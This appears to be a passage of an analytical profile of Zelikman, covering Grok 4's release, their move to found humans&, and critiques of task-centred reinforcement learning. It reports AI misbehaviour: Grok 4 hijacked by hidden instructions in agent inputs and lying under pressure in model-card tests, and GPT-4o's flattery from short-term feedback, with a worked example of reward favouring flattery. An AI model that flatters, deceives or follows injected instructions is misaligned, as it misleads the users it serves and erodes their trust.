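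Others doubted how much the scores would matter in practice. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, thought the model was unlikely to draw many users away from its competitors despite the benchmarks and the tenfold increase in RL. Alex Olteanu of the education company DataCamp praised its mathematics and programming but told Scientific American, in *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, that it had struggled with a 170-page PDF. Users also noticed that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's statements and answered accordingly.

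xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although other leading labs usually published one, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It has one short paragraph on training. In it, xAI lists human feedback and grading by a model as sources of reward, alongside the verifiable rewards it had emphasized in July. Some of the RL therefore relied on judgments that a program can't check. xAI doesn't give the proportions, any compute figures or any account of how it trained the model to use tools.

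Most of the card concerns safety. In one test, malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs took control of it 2% of the time. Grok 4 did worse on a test that pressures models to lie, contradicting its own beliefs in 43% of cases. In both tests, the model had the protective instructions that xAI gives it before each conversation. Microsoft, which offers xAI's model through its Azure cloud service, ran its own tests and found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated for that service.

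xAI continued with this kind of training. In September 2025 it released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that it described as "trained end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning", a phrase that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out with the model this time. Paster reports leading the team responsible for it; Zelikman left xAI that month.

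## Leaving xAI and criticising task-centred reinforcement learning

Zelikman left xAI in September 2025, two months after the Grok 4 launch. They have said more about why they started a new company than about why they left xAI. On No Priors, in an episode published on 9 October, they said they had gone into AI because they thought a great deal of human talent was going to waste, and that automation would free people to use it. They came to think this was harder than it sounded, because a model first has to understand what people are trying to do. In their view, current models were strong at arithmetic and other checkable work but weak at understanding people.

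This explains the new company and may explain the departure, but Zelikman is not known to have publicly criticised xAI in particular. They also spoke at a TED AI conference that month, and TED AI still listed them as an xAI researcher.

Other senior people left xAI in the same period. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang, another co-founder, stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Wu and Ba left the following month, by which time half of the twelve co-founders had gone. The known reasons vary too much to infer Zelikman's from them.

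### The founding of humans&

Zelikman is chief executive and one of the five founders of humans&. Yuchen He also came from xAI, and Andi Peng had worked on training Claude at Anthropic. The other two are Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee, and Noah Goodman, Zelikman's doctoral adviser. Harik, Goodman and Zelikman had co-authored Quiet-STaR, so the founders have closer ties to that research than to xAI.

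In January 2026 humans& announced a $480 million seed round. The round valued the company at about $4.48 billion before it had a public product, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. Investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture arm. Scale Venture Partners dates its first investment to October 2025, so Zelikman had raised some money within weeks of leaving xAI. The size of the round shows that investors had confidence in the founders, but it isn't evidence that the founders' criticism of the industry is right.

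### Rewarding one reply at a time

Zelikman objects to rewarding a model on separate, checkable tasks, which can be called task-centred RL. They argued on the podcast that developers treat a conversation as a series of single turns, so models don't learn the long-term effects of what they say. The results include sycophancy, where a model flatters people or agrees with them to please them, and a loss of users' trust.

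Suppose someone shows a model a weak business plan. The model can flatter them or be candid, and the user then scores each of its next three replies. The scores are invented:

| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Candour | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The flattered user is pleased at first, then acts on the plan and finds it doesn't work. Training that scores only the first reply rewards flattery more than candour (0.9 to 0.6), while training that scores the whole conversation rewards candour more (2.2 to 1.3).

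Scoring every turn separately doesn't solve this. Training would then use the two scores of 0.2, but it would apply them to the second and third replies, which may have been good attempts to repair the damage. The flattering first reply that caused the damage would still score 0.9.

Training has to credit the first reply with at least part of what happens later. RL researchers usually do this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The value of the first reply is then

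V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the scores for the three turns. Candour wins if 0.6 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² is greater than 0.9 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ², which is true whenever γ is above about 0.37. So in this example training doesn't need to care about the future as much as the present. It only needs to give the future some weight.

OpenAI had already had a similar problem. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is good evidence for Zelikman's point because a competitor was explaining its own mistake, five months before the podcast.

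But the short-term feedback in the GPT-4o episode included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery can't raise a model's score when a program checks its answers to competition problems. The episode is therefore evidence against rewarding immediate approval, and much weaker evidence against training on the mathematics and coding problems that xAI used for Grok 3. Most companies also do both kinds of training.

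Longer RL episodes alone would not solve the problem. Agent RL, which Zelikman worked on for Grok 4, already spreads one score over dozens of steps, but its episodes usually don't involve a person. A search engine returns its results regardless of how the model treated it ten steps earlier, while a person may have lost patience, changed their mind or learned something.

### Why long-term data is hard to get

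Zelikman acknowledged on the podcast that data on long-term interactions is hard to collect, and compared the problem to studying a disease that progresses slowly. A program can check a mathematics answer in a fraction of a second, but it may take a year to find out whether a model's advice helped someone's career, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

The result would also be hard to interpret. Someone who talks to a model 200 times in a year and then gets a promotion might have got it anyway. Even if the model helped, the developer would have to work out which of the 200 conversations mattered. This is the credit assignment problem again, with far more noise and far fewer episodes. The developer would also have to follow the same people for months, which raises privacy problems.

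One way around this is to simulate the user. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu, Michel Galley, Baolin Peng and colleagues had a second language model play the user for several further turns, then rewarded each reply according to how the simulated conversations turned out. In a test with 201 people, the resulting model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. This supports Zelikman's claim that looking beyond the next reply helps. But the method covers only a single session, and a simulated user can't show how a real one will feel about the advice months later.

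A longer horizon can also make things worse if the reward is wrong. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever a user comes back the next day. Flattery might now score 0.9 on every turn, because some people will keep returning to a model that calls them brilliant. Training on the whole relationship would reinforce flattery more strongly than training on one reply would. To get candour, the developer has to measure whether the person is better off, and nobody has a good automatic test for that.

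Zelikman also thinks companies have invested too little in memory, a model's ability to keep track of a person across conversations. A model that remembered that a user had an exam next week could take it into account without being told again. Memory would help users however the model was trained, but it also matters for training, since a model can't learn to act on someone's long-term goals without access to those goals.

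### Whether people raise the ceiling

AI companies increasingly try to build systems that need no human supervision, because these are cheaper to run. On the podcast, Zelikman argued that this approach limits what AI can achieve. People can correct a model's errors, and together they may reach results that neither would alone.

Correction is valuable in long tasks. The agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 55% chance of finishing 30 steps without an error. Its chance of finishing ten steps without an error is about 82%. If a person reviews each block of ten steps and sends back any that contains a mistake, each block takes 1.22 tries on average, and the agent finishes the task correctly after about 37 steps. This generously assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. A program that could spot the same mistakes would do just as well and cost less, so the argument for using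 a person is strongest where no program can tell whether the work is good.

A researcher who joined the company makes roughly this case in *On joining humans&* (2026). The researcher accepts that letting AI work unsupervised for longer and longer may be fine for tasks people can specify or measure completely, but in other projects people don't know what they want at the start and find out by trying things. The researcher also makes a moral argument that people get meaning from having control over their lives, which would still hold if unsupervised AI did better work.

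In an interview with TechCrunch, Zelikman gave the example of choosing the company's logo. Everyone had a different preference, and they had to get into one room and talk it through to decide. An AI could easily generate a thousand logos, but it couldn't have looked up the right one because the founders hadn't yet agreed on what they wanted.

The general evidence on human-AI teams is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in decisions, such as spotting fake reviews, and to improve results in creative tasks, such as writing text. Teams also did better in tasks where the person alone outperformed the AI. If that pattern holds, people will add something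 in fewer tasks as models improve. Zelikman could correctly reply that the AI in these experiments wasn't trained to collaborate, but that would make the higher ceiling a prediction rather than something researchers have observed.

Mathematics in 2026 gives examples on both sides. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The year's most famous result, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), therefore involved a person. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI gave another model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress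 on 372 of them, or about 9%, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Perhaps mathematicians working alongside the model would have solved more, but models can evidently achieve a lot with almost no human help, at least where the problem is already well defined.

### Whether RL can produce new ideas

36Kr, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Zelikman also criticised RL for often entrenching a model's existing biases instead of producing new insight. 36Kr published this in translation, so Zelikman may have put it differently in English.

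A plausible mechanism is that RL can only build on what the model has already tried, and the model rarely tries unusual methods. Suppose that it solves a problem by a familiar method in 40% of attempts and by an unusual one in 2%, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn full marks, but in eight attempts there is only about a 15% chance that the unusual one appears at all. Most of the time, training therefore reinforces the familiar method alone, and the unusual one becomes rarer still. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward learns nothing.

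Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

They found that the RL models won when k was small and the original models won when k was large. An invented pair of problems shows how that can happen:

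| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made this model much more useful to anyone who asks a question only once, but the model can no longer solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found that the original models could already produce most of the reasoning their RL models used. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, could enable it to solve new problems.

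That result is about as close to a test of Zelikman's claim as an experiment could get, but later work has weakened it in two ways. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so pure guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the RL model beat the original model at every k on AIME. Zelikman and colleagues had found the same weakness in STaR, where some right answers came from bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read through the reasoning for some of the hardest problems and usually found at least one sound solution from the original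 model, so guessing probably explains only part of their result.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues asked whether earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles, with measures to keep its attempts varied. The model learned to solve some problems that the original failed no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest where the original had been weak. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, as Yue and colleagues had found. RL can apparently widen or narrow that range, depending on the problems and the length of training.

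Companies that use a great deal of RL have produced ideas that are new by any reasonable standard. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

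A defender of Zelikman's claim could say that the insight came from pretraining and that RL only made it easier to reach. The proofs alone can't rule this out, but the distinction matters less if the original model was extremely unlikely to produce the insight. If that model would have written the crucial argument once in a trillion attempts, and RL raised that to once in a hundred, then in practice RL is the reason anyone has the proof. An experiment with 1,024 attempts would almost certainly not find a solution that rare in the original model.

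So the claim now looks wrong about mathematics, though it may hold up better elsewhere. Task-centred RL should work best in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. No such check exists for a question like how to run a school, and a model may well go on repeating whatever its raters already liked. The mathematical results of 2026 are not evidence either way about whether that will happen.

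### RL with different rewards

Zelikman hasn't given up on RL. Felicis, which invested in humans&, says the company is "expanding the aperture on reinforcement learning". Scale Venture Partners describes models that help users clarify what they want, propose plans, negotiate trade-offs and keep track of context over time. Investors have an incentive to make a company sound distinctive, but these aims match Zelikman's argument. The dispute is over what to reward, since a program can't easily score these abilities.

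In 2026, humans& introduced the models Ampersand and Ampersand Tutor. Teaching illustrates Zelikman's argument well, because the reply that helps a student most now can do harm later. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

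A developer who rewarded only correct practice answers would have missed the harm from the ordinary chatbot. The experiment is therefore some of the best evidence for Zelikman's position, although the researchers fixed the problem by changing the chatbot's instructions and adding teachers' hints, without any new RL. Showing that humans& has a better training method would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained on separate tasks and the other on longer interactions, and following students until the exam.

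Zelikman presents all this mainly as a way to make AI more useful to people. They also argue that keeping people involved helps AI stay in line with human values. But no public statement by Zelikman is known about catastrophic risks from AI or about xAI's conduct, including its release of Grok 4 without a model card while they worked there.
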